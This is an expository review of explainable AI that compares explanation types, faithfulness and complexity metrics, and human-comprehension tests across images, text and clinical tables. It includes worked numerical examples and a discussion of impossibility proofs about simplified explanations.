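# Complexity, faithfulness and human understanding of explanations for images, text and clinical tables

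## Explanations, their complexity and their faithfulness

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops ways to show people why a model produced a particular output. A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a row of blood results, into a prediction. Some models are small enough to read in full, like a points score that a doctor can add up on paper. The neural networks behind most image and language systems are far too large for that. A complete printout of their arithmetic would be exact but unusable, so an explanation has to leave things out. This section covers how much detail an explanation needs to still describe the model, and how much people can follow.

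### Three predictions and seven kinds of explanation

In three invented examples, an image classifier labels a photograph of a dog "Labrador", a language model rates the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive, and a hospital's model uses a table of about forty measurements to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease at 31%.

| Kind of explanation | Photograph: "Labrador" | Review: positive | Patient: 31% risk |
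|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Strong colour over the muzzle and ears | "superb" +0.6, "drags" −0.3 | Blood pressure +9 points, cholesterol +6, never smoked −4 |
| Surrogate | A ten-term formula that imitates the classifier on altered copies of this photograph | A short weighted word list that imitates the model on cut-down copies of this review | A small decision tree that imitates the model across all patients |
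| Rule | If the muzzle and ear patches are visible, then "Labrador" | If "superb" occurs, then positive | If blood pressure is above 160 and cholesterol is high, then high risk |
| Counterfactual | The same dog with a long golden coat: "golden retriever" | "…but the acting is passable": negative | Blood pressure of 135 in place of 165: 19% |
| Concept | "Short coat", "broad muzzle" | "Praise for actors" outweighs "complaint about pace" | "Poor blood-vessel health" |
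| Example | Four similar training photographs, all Labradors | Two similar reviews, both positive | Three similar past patients and what happened to them |
| Text from the model | "The broad head and short coat suggest a Labrador." | "The praise is stronger than the complaint." | "High blood pressure is the main concern." |

An attribution scores each part of the input for its contribution to the prediction. Colouring an image by these scores produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map; in a text, the scores appear as highlighted words. Scores for single parts cannot show that two parts matter together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" matters because it occurs in both the claim and the evidence. Scores for pairs of words or phrases can capture this match, but they make the explanation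 longer, since a text of *n* words has *n* single scores and *n* × *n* pair scores.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or near one case. The classic local method is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). To explain the rating of a review, LIME makes many copies with words deleted at random and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's outputs from which words are present, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real review and limiting how many words the formula can use. For a photograph, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. The formula's coefficients also score parts of the input, so LIME uses a surrogate to produce an attribution, and those two rows of the table overlap in this case. *What Makes a Good Explanation?*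 (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two on the grounds that a surrogate makes its own prediction, which can be compared with the model's, while a list of scores alone does not.

A rule states conditions and an outcome, and a decision tree combines rules that share their first conditions. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different prediction. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) describes its typical reader as someone whose loan application failed and who wants to know how to get approval. That reader learns one way to get approval but may learn little about what else affects the model's prediction.

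Concept explanations use named properties, such as "striped" or "irregular border", that a person would recognise but that need not be inputs to the model. A concept bottleneck model first maps the input to concepts and then predicts from those concepts. With other models, someone has to show afterwards that the concept corresponds to something inside the model. Example explanations show past cases that are either similar to the present one or typical of a class (prototypes).

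Text written by the model is the most flexible kind of explanation, but also the least closely tied to how the model reached its prediction. Sun distinguishes systems that predict first and explain afterwards, systems that write the explanation first and predict from it, and systems that learn to produce both together. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced step-by-step reasoning mainly to get better answers. People came to read it as an account of how the model reached those answers, though fluent wording is not evidence that the account is right.

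The columns of the table are data types: image, text and table. Each can be explained in more than one format, meaning the form in which the reader sees the explanation, such as a heatmap, chart, sentence or rule. The patient's attribution could be a bar chart or a sentence ("mostly blood pressure, then cholesterol"), and a radiology system could describe a region in words rather than colour it. Ma distinguishes the type of an explanation from its "modality", by which he means the format. Many other writers use "modality" for the data type, as do the sections below. The distinction between data type and format matters most when comparing studies. An experiment with heatmaps on photographs and another with sentences about reviews differ in both data and format, and either could explain a difference in their results.

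### Complexity, faithfulness and plausibility

Explanation complexity is how much a reader must take in, meaning the number of features, words, rules, concepts or regions and how they combine. Subhash and colleagues define it as cognitive effort but acknowledge that the published formulas measure size in various ways. Size is easy to count, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. *Wrapper Boxes* (2023), which covers models that base each prediction on particular training cases, uses the number of cases shown.

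The effort needed to understand an explanation also depends on the reader. Five unfamiliar laboratory abbreviations may take a patient more effort than fifteen take a cardiologist, who can hold several of them in mind as a single item, "kidney function", which psychologists call a cognitive chunk. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly noted that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a layperson would do better with a few weighted features.

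Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes or relies on. Fidelity is a numerical score of faithfulness, such as the rate at which a surrogate agrees with the original model. Many authors treat the two words as synonyms, and some prefer "correctness". Sun stresses that every fidelity score is a proxy that rests on assumptions, because nobody can observe a large model's reasons directly.

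Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models*, define accuracy as agreement with the truth and fidelity as agreement with the black box's outputs, right or wrong. If a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 patients as high or low risk, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90, the surrogate could classify anywhere from 70 to 90 patients correctly. It would get 70 right if all ten disagreements were on patients the model classified correctly, and 90 if they were all on patients the model misclassified. The surrogate with 90 correct answers would be better for classifying patients, but it would explain the model no better than the one with 70. It would also hide ten of the model's twenty mistakes, because it would classify those patients correctly.

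Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted the background and not the tumour would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be faithful, and it would be very useful to the hospital because it would reveal the classifier's flaw.

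Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in text. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet for one post LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. The training data supported the explanation: "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. This check is important because an odd explanation on its own could mean either that the model relies on irrelevant features or that the explanation method misdescribed a sensible model.

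The reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is harder to notice because nothing looks wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), point to systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its output sounds human because it was trained to, but nothing ties that output to the prediction. They judged that such an explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) extended the concern to large language models, arguing that training on human preferences could make their explanations less faithful. By 2026 researchers had many more tests for faithfulness, but Sun concludes that it remains unclear whether the tests measure faithfulness or only a model's consistency with itself.

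### Two trade-offs that share a name

People often say that there is a trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability, because a simple model that anybody can read may predict less well than a complex one. There is a separate trade-off in how long an explanation is, because a short one may describe the model less faithfully than a long one.

If the hospital replaces its risk model with a five-item points score, staff can read the whole model, but its predictions may be worse. If the hospital instead keeps the original model and shows doctors only the five inputs with the largest scores, the predictions stay the same, but those five inputs may not accurately reflect what the model did with all forty. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) describes both options and raises the question of fidelity only for the surrogate.

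*Improving Explanations* (2026) reports that it is still disputed whether simple models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews one comparison over sixteen biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models performed better by a limited margin, and another in public policy that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ran sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparse structure took significantly longer to train. These results do not directly show how much a short explanation distorts a complex model.

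The two trade-offs meet when a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. The explanation is then perfectly faithful by construction, and the only way to shorten it is to change the model. For all other models, there is still a tension between the faithfulness and the simplicity of the explanation, which is the trade-off discussed from here on. Ribeiro and colleagues called it the "fidelity-interpretability trade-off" and built it into LIME, which looks for the surrogate that minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the model near the case and one for complexity.

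### Measuring whether people understand

Researchers who penalise complexity are only guessing at what readers will understand. To find out what people take from an explanation, they have to define understanding and then test for it. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats understanding as having one or more abilities, from recognising content to designing it. On that view, each test measures an ability, and a person can have one ability without another.

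The commonest objective test is forward simulation: the participant sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. Simulatability is how accurately people can do this. One weakness is that they may succeed without the explanation. Anyone who knows dogs can predict a good dog classifier by naming the breed. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, blocked that route by using artificial curves that meant nothing to their 200 participants, with highlights over the stretch that determined the class. A second weakness then appeared. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 16 of 20 outputs from fully correct highlights, only 12 could name the pattern behind them. Nine named a wrong one. (Some may have known the pattern and lacked the words for it, as Baer and colleagues allow.)

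Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can tell how changes to the input would change the output. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants alter an attribute to get a different prediction. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people, and language models standing in for people, use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to altered questions. This comes closer to testing whether people understand the model's logic, but the score depends on which alterations the researchers choose, and a language model's success at the task is only indirect evidence about human readers. The task can also be laborious. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, counterfactual questions took people nearly two minutes on average, against about fifty seconds for plain prediction. Accuracy was also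 lower, perhaps because each question required several simulations in a row, so a poor score may reflect fatigue or losing count rather than poor understanding.

An easier test is to ask comprehension questions, such as which feature had the largest weight or what the second rule requires. Correct answers show that a person can read the explanation, but not that the explanation is good, since someone can answer every question about an unfaithful chart correctly and still come away with a false picture of the model.

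In error-detection tests, participants say when the model is wrong, which explanations are often meant to help them do. Here, too, participants can rely on prior knowledge instead of the explanation. A participant who rejects every output catches every error, so researchers must also count false alarms. Scores are also hard to compare with those from other tests. In the group-recommendation study, people did best at error detection, but those questions had two possible answers, while the others had at least four.

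Some researchers measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, rather than whether people understand them. They usually distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Better decisions may be what matters to a hospital, but they are a poor measure of comprehension. If the model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, the doctor can gain 20 percentage points in accuracy by always deferring to the model, without understanding the explanation.

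Self-report, in which participants rate how well they understood, is the easiest measure to collect. Ma notes that people often believe they understand a model better than they do. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most, averaged across conditions). In the group with the least accurate highlights, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to chance.

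## How complexity and faithfulness are measured for each type of data

Testing people takes time and money, so researchers usually start with faithfulness and complexity scores that a computer can calculate. A few formulas work for any data, but most suit only one type because they depend on altering the input, which is done differently for each type, for example by blurring a photograph, deleting a word or swapping a blood result. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless a source is named.

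### Surrogates: agreement with the model

A surrogate makes its own predictions, so its fidelity is easy to calculate. Run the model *f* and the surrogate *g* on the same *n* cases and count the matches:

fidelity = (number of cases where *g*(x) = *f*(x)) / *n*

The surrogate from the earlier example agreed with the hospital's model on 90 of 100 patients, so it scores 0.90. If the output is a number, such as a percentage risk, the average squared difference between the two models' outputs replaces the count, and lower is better. Subhash and colleagues point out that this is a comparison of two functions and isn't specific to explanations, so any measure of fit will work.

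The choice of measure matters when one outcome is rare. If the model labels only 5 of 100 patients high-risk, a surrogate that labels every patient low-risk has a fidelity of 0.95 but a false-negative rate of 1, because it misses all 5 patients the model flagged. A local surrogate, such as LIME's, is scored on altered copies of a single input, so its score also depends on how much those copies differ from the original.

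### Heatmaps: deletion and insertion curves

Most faithfulness tests change the input and record how the model's output changes, because an attribution makes no prediction of its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use a common notation for eight of these tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

To get a deletion score for the Labrador photograph, a program ranks the pixels by their heatmap scores. It then sets them to zero (black) in batches, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability the model still gives to "Labrador" after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels deleted. If the highlighted pixels matter, the probability falls early and the area is small. Suppose the probability goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 as the program deletes each quarter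 of the image, which gives an area of 0.30. A heatmap that highlights the lawn might give 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.10, with an area of 0.64.

Insertion does the opposite, starting from a blurred copy of the image and restoring the sharp pixels in the same order. A good heatmap makes the probability recover early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), overwrites small squares with random pixel values and averages the fall in the model's score.

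All of these measures use only the order in which the heatmap ranks the pixels. A heatmap that scores the muzzle at 0.9 and the ears at 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.49, although the two look quite different to a viewer. The experiments on images address whether a good curve goes with better human predictions.

### Highlighted words: sufficiency and comprehensiveness

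For text, the two standard measures compare the model's probability for its original answer on three versions of the input:

sufficiency loss = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words only)

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

Suppose an explanation highlights "acting" and "superb" in the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full sentence, 0.80 on the two highlighted words alone and 0.35 on the sentence without them. The sufficiency loss is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. A good explanation has a low sufficiency loss, because the highlighted words alone give nearly the same probability, and a high comprehensiveness, because the remaining words give little support for the prediction.

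The two measures can disagree. In "Superb acting, truly superb", highlighting only the first "superb" would give a small sufficiency loss, but deleting it would change almost nothing because the second one remains. Conversely, deleting "not" from "not bad" may flip the rating, but "not" alone doesn't support any rating.

Subhash and colleagues use sufficiency to check whether an explanation left out important words, and comprehensiveness to check whether it included unimportant ones. This interpretation works only if the number of highlighted words is fixed, because highlighting the whole sentence gives a sufficiency loss of zero, and adding an irrelevant word does not lower comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced both measures, therefore also averaged them over highlights of several lengths, from the top 1% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the top 50%.

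Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) faced a harder version of the same problem in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, because they compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. The top-ranked item could contain one token, two or many, so they matched the number of distinct tokens before scoring. They also counted changed predictions rather than differences in probability. Under that rule, the fall from 0.90 to 0.35 counts as a full success because it changes the prediction, while a fall to 0.55 would not count at all.

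With BERT and BART, two small language models that were already old by then, single tokens scored best on comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, and phrase pairs scored best on sufficiency in 7 of 12. The more faithful format therefore depended on the measure, even when the explanations were the same length.

### Tables: additivity, precision and coverage

Attributions for tables often come with an exact accounting rule. The scores must add up to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for some reference:

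sum of all scores = *f*(x) − *f*(reference)

If the hospital's model predicts a risk of 18% for its reference patient and 31% for this patient, the forty scores must sum to 13 percentage points. Blood pressure (+9), cholesterol (+6) and never having smoked (−4) account for 11 of those points, and the other thirty-seven features account for the remaining 2. SHAP, the best-known method of this kind, uses the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, it adds the features in every possible order and averages how much adding each one changes the prediction. The section on patient records compares SHAP with LIME on four healthcare datasets.

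Additivity is a weak guarantee of faithfulness. Any forty numbers that sum to 13 satisfy it, so swapping the scores for blood pressure and cholesterol would make the explanation wrong without changing the total. A stricter version requires the scores in every subset of a given size to add up to the effect of removing that subset. Subhash and colleagues note that this version takes a lot of computation to check and holds only if the model behaves linearly around the input and the reference.

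Evaluating a rule requires both its coverage and its precision. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies, and precision is the share of those cases in which the model gives the rule's answer. Suppose a rule predicts high risk for patients with blood pressure above 160 and high cholesterol. If it applies to 80 of 1,000 patients and the model calls 72 of them high-risk, its coverage is 80/1,000 = 0.08 and its precision is 72/80 = 0.90. Dropping the cholesterol condition might extend the rule to 200 patients, of whom the model calls 130 high-risk. The shorter rule would have a higher coverage of 0.20 but a lower precision of 0.65.

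### Measuring how much there is to read

The simplest measure of complexity for an attribution or a linear surrogate is the number of non-zero features. It works for LIME's ten-term formula but is close to useless for a heatmap, because nearly every pixel has some small score. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative, effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. Explaining the patient's risk might take three features for an error below 2 points and twelve for an error below half a point. The length of an explanation then depends on how much unfaithfulness the reader will accept.

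Entropy measures how evenly an attribution spreads its scores. First divide the absolute value of each score by the total, so that each feature has a share *p*ᵢ, and then calculate:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Four shares of 25% give an entropy of 1.39. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17, although both lists have four non-zero entries. Raising *e* to these values gives the equivalent number of equally important features, 4 and 1.2. Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient but doubt that it always matches what people find complex. The maximum entropy also grows with the length of the list, from 2.3 for ten words to 10.8 for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so Sun and colleagues cut all their lists for a given text to the same length before they compared entropies.

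Researchers usually measure the complexity of rules by counting the rules, the conditions in the longest rule, the conditions in total, and how often the same feature or term recurs. The blood-pressure rule above has one line and two conditions. Some researchers also count cognitive chunks.

The obvious measure of complexity for a concept explanation is the number of concepts. A separate score measures whether there are enough of them. It divides the accuracy a predictor can reach from the concepts alone by the model's accuracy, after subtracting chance accuracy from both. If the model is right 90% of the time, the predictor 80% and guessing 50%, the score is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Papers present this score as a measure of faithfulness, but it compares both the predictor and the model with the true labels, so the predictor could get as many cases right as the model while making its mistakes on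 different ones.

Heatmaps are the most awkward to measure. Subhash and colleagues found that papers on images define complexity as "visual clarity", meaning how clean the map looks. One way to measure this is to compress the heatmap and record the file size. Scattered speckles take more bytes than a single smooth patch. The size also depends on the resolution, colour scale and file format, so these must be the same for all the maps. File size can also mislead, because a regular checkerboard compresses very well but would give a viewer no information.

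None of these counts means the same thing across data types. Ten pixels are 0.02% of a 224 × 224 photograph and practically invisible, while a viewer may recognize ten thousand adjacent pixels at a glance as "the left ear". Ten consecutive words can form a clause that takes a few seconds to read, but if the words are picked from across a page, the reader has to guess the grammar that connects them. Ten laboratory values each come with a name, number, unit and normal range, and the reader must already know what each test is for. Counting ears, phrases and organ systems would be a fairer comparison, but the score would then depend on how someone chose the groups.

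### What to put in place of a deleted part

Nearly all the faithfulness tests above remove part of the input, but most models can't accept an input with missing values. A network trained on forty measurements, for example, needs forty numbers. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found the same problem in explanation methods. It identified 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, that score features by simulating their removal, but they do so in different ways. Some insert zeros or default values, some blur part of an image, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model for each set of features.

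Covering part of a photograph with a black square adds sharp edges and corners, and a model trained on ordinary photographs has probably been trained on few images with such holes. If the square covers a Labrador's muzzle, the probability of "Labrador" may drop because the muzzle is missing or because the image is unlike the training data, and the deletion curve cannot distinguish between these causes. Setting pixels to zero can also change very little if they are already dark, as in a black Labrador's fur. Blurring creates fewer false edges, but it keeps the colour and rough shape of what it was supposed to delete.

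Words are easier to delete, since most language models accept texts of any length, but the remaining text is often ungrammatical. Without its highlighted words, the review reads "The plot drags, but the is", so some of the 0.55 in the worked example could be the model's response to broken grammar. Other deletions leave the text grammatical but change its meaning, as when deleting "not" from "not worth seeing" turns a criticism into a recommendation.

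When a faithfulness test replaces values in a clinical table, it can create a patient who could not exist. Zero is a reasonable neutral value for a pixel but not for blood pressure. An average is plausible on its own, but it may not fit the patient's other measurements. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 190 over 130, replacing only the first figure with an average of 125 puts the upper reading below the lower one. Some hospital models accept "missing" as a value, but that also carries information, because doctors tend to order a medical test when they suspect something.

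Covert and colleagues argue for replacing the removed features with values that are plausible given all the remaining features, and averaging the model's output over those values. This means drawing the removed features from their conditional distribution. For the patient above, the upper readings would come from people whose lower reading is also about 130. Covert and colleagues show that this is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability, once one assumes a distribution for the data.

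This method does not suit every purpose, however. If the lower reading nearly determines the upper one, removing the upper one this way changes little, even in a model that relies on it heavily. The method then measures how much information a feature adds, which is not quite the same as how much the model uses it. It also requires estimating the plausible values, which is much harder for a missing muzzle than for a missing blood test.

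Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data. But forty features have about a trillion possible subsets, too many to retrain a model for each, and a retrained model is different from the one being explained.

### Why the measures disagree

Better replacements would not be enough to make the scores agree. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a small artificial model that has four features, each present or absent, and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing a feature means switching it off, and every output they need is known. They compare three attributions by sufficiency loss, comprehensiveness and infidelity. For the first two measures, the highlight is the two top-ranked features. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs, here when features are switched off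 one at a time.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features produce almost none of the score on their own. The third has the worst infidelity, but it picks out features 3 and 4, a pair the model relies on heavily. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely substitute for the other.

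To locate such disagreements, Shanklin and colleagues write each measure as a case of one general formula, the "faithfulness functional", which has three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the test sets against the original. The assessment is the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation is the way the test combines the results into one number, usually a mean and sometimes a correlation. Three measures that all check whether disturbing the important features moves the output still differ when written this way:

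| Measure and typical data | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, images | Top-ranked squares overwritten with random pixels | A fall in the score | Mean over growing numbers of squares |
| Comprehensiveness, text | Highlighted words deleted | A fall in the score | One comparison, or a mean over several lengths |
| Prediction gap on important features, tables | Random noise added to the top-ranked values | A change in either direction | Mean over growing numbers of features |

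They argue that the measures disagree because attributions and highlights are ambiguous. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the rating depends on the word, or that the word is enough for the rating, and anyone designing a test has to choose one meaning. On this view, the measures are different ways to specify what faithfulness requires, rather than rival theories of it or noisy measurements of a single quantity. That requirement is incomplete until somebody says what the explanation is for.

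The argument is convincing for the measures it covers, which all evaluate explanations using the model's outputs. The framework allows only tests of that kind, so Shanklin and colleagues partly built in the common standard they find. They acknowledge that someone could hold a different view, that a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation, and this would be a deeper disagreement.

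Their main case concerns a table. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a form of Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

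Scoring each factor by how much correcting it alone would change the result does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. The scores also depend on the reference profile used for comparison. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each measurement. Shanklin and colleagues prefer an applicant who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short.

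Raw faithfulness scores therefore have no common unit across data types. A comprehensiveness of 0.55 on reviews and an AOPC of 0.55 on photographs come from different alterations, and a prediction gap of 0.55 on patient records can also include changes that would lower the other two scores. Using one formula everywhere would make the assessment and aggregation the same, but the comparisons would still differ, because no replacement for a word is equivalent to a replacement for a blood test result.

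Researchers can still use the scores to rank explanations by a stated criterion if the data type, model, replacement for deleted parts and explanation length stay the same. They can also report how much better an explanation scores than a random one of the same size, as Sun and colleagues did. Even that margin is not fully comparable across images, text and tables, because the damage done by random deletion depends on the data and on what replaces the deleted parts.

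## Why a simpler explanation leaves something out

LIME and similar methods build the trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity into the sum they minimise:

infidelity(*f*, *g*) + λ × complexity(*g*)

Here *f* is the model and *g* is a candidate explanation. Infidelity is usually the average squared difference between their outputs, and complexity is usually the number of features *g* uses. The parameter λ (lambda) is the largest increase in infidelity allowed for each feature removed. When λ is zero, the method matches the model's outputs as closely as it can. When λ is very large, it returns an explanation with no features, which gives the same output for every input.

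The result also depends on how much weight each input gets. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) write several well-known methods as versions of this sum, in which *g* is a linear formula and each altered copy of the input has a weight. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. KernelSHAP, a way of estimating Shapley values, uses weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, whether or not the formula matches the model's predictions well near the original. Two methods can therefore explain the same prediction with the same kind of formula but different coefficients.

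### A model with an interaction

Suppose a hospital's model calculates a risk score from three findings, each either present (1) or absent (0):

risk = 4*a* + 2*b* + *c* + 4*ab*

The last term is an interaction, which adds 4 points only when a patient has both *a* and *b*. Suppose also that each finding occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other two. The scores then average 4.5, with a variance of 14.25.

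An additive explanation gives each finding a fixed number of points and adds them up. The table lists the additive explanations that fit best, then one that includes the interaction. The last column is for a patient who has only *a*, whose true score is 4.

| Explanation | Formula | Variance captured | Score with only *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | 1.5 + 6*a* | 63% | 7.5 |
| *a* and *b*, added | −0.5 + 6*a* + 4*b* | 91% | 5.5 |
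| *a*, *b* and *c*, added | −1 + 6*a* + 4*b* + *c* | 93% | 5 |
| *a*, *b* and their interaction | 0.5 + 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab* | 98% | 4.5 |

The additive explanations with one, two and three features have average squared errors of 5.25, 1.25 and 1.00. With a penalty of λ = 1 per feature, their totals are 6.25, 3.25 and 4.00, so the method keeps two features. It would keep all three if λ were 0.1 and only one if λ were 5. We can't tell from the calculation which value is best, because λ sets how many squared risk points of error an extra feature must remove to be kept, and there is no natural standard for that number.

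The two-feature formula captures 91% of the variance, but it is off by half a point for half of the patients and by 1.5 points for the rest. Its weight for *a* is also misleading. The formula always adds the average effect of 6 points for *a*, while the model adds 4 points for a patient without *b* and 8 points for a patient with *b*.

Adding *c* to this formula raises the variance captured by about 2 percentage points, while adding the interaction raises it by 7. Both make the formula one term longer, so the kind of term matters as well as the number of terms. A small decision tree does even better for its size, capturing 95% of the variance with only two yes/no questions, which is more than the additive formula captures with all three findings. The tree predicts 1.5 points without *a*, 4.5 with *a* but not *b*, and 10.5 with both.

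Whether the method finds these better explanations depends on what *g* may contain and how the penalty counts it. A method restricted to additive formulas cannot find the interaction. If the formula already contains *a* and *b*, adding the interaction doesn't increase a penalty that counts features, but it increases a penalty that counts terms by as much as adding *c* would. A reader may find the interaction harder to understand than *c*, because it requires thinking about two findings together.

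Methods that score features by removing them have the same problem. Covert and colleagues classify these methods partly by how they summarise each feature's influence, and the summaries divide up an interaction differently. Take a patient with *a* and *b* but not *c*, whose score is 10. Removing only *a* lowers the score by 8 and removing only *b* lowers it by 6, a total of 14. If we start with neither finding, adding only *a* raises the score by 4 and adding only *b* raises it by 2, a total of 6. Shapley values average over both orders of adding the findings and give 6 and 4, which add up to the patient's score of 10. Each pair of numbers is a correct answer to a different question, but none shows that 4 of the 10 points depend on having both findings.

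The loss also depends on which combinations of features occur in real patients. If everyone with *a* also had *b*, the interaction term would equal 4*a*, and the additive formula 8*a* + 2*b* + *c* would match the model on every real patient. But if treatment removed *b* and left *a*, the formula would give 8 points and the model would give 4.

### What the impossibility proofs establish

The example shows a loss in one model. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a general result using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs on at least one input.

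The proof is by contradiction. If the simpler explanation gave the same output as the model on every input, its program would also compute the model. That program would be shorter than the model's shortest program, which is impossible. The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about neural networks, human readers or data, which makes it very general but also limits what follows from it.

The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation gives at least one wrong output. Forty yes/no findings can combine in about a trillion ways, and an explanation that disagreed with the model on just one combination would count as unfaithful. Rao also derives a lower bound on the size of the worst error, equal to the smallest possible gap between the model's output and any other output. For a yes/no model, this bound amounts to one wrong answer. For a risk score that can take any value, the bound is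 zero because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

"Simpler" here means simpler than the shortest program that computes the same function as the network, and that program may be far smaller than the network. A network with a billion weights might compute only a five-item points score, which would then be a short and perfectly faithful explanation. Rao proves that functions with short programs have equally short exact explanations. But no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a function's shortest program, so a hospital cannot use the theorem to find out whether its own network has such an explanation.

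Program length is also a poor measure of reading effort. A three-line program can repeat a calculation a million times, which nobody could follow by hand, while a long list of familiar exceptions may be easy to look up. The theory also treats a reader's prior knowledge as a detail. A cardiologist and a patient know different things, much as two programming languages have different built-in functions. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, which is negligible for a very large program. But explanations for people are short, and the constant could easily be larger than the length of the explanation.

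Finally, the theorem covers all possible inputs, including ones that never occur. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and an explanation of a dog classifier could be wrong about all of these without misleading anyone. Rao takes this into account in a separate result about models whose output changes gradually. Such a model can be described by dividing the range of each input into intervals and recording one output for each combination. Ten intervals for each of forty inputs would need 10⁴⁰ entries. The table can be much smaller if the data vary in fewer ways than there are inputs. For 1,000 measurements that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000. These are upper limits based on a deliberately crude description, and some models need far fewer numbers. For example, a model that adds up forty inputs needs only about forty.

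Rao also claims that no regulation can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible explanation error together. This does not follow, because the proofs show only that the error is greater than zero, not that it is large enough to matter in practice. It is still sensible to recommend, more modestly, that regulators specify both how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will tolerate.

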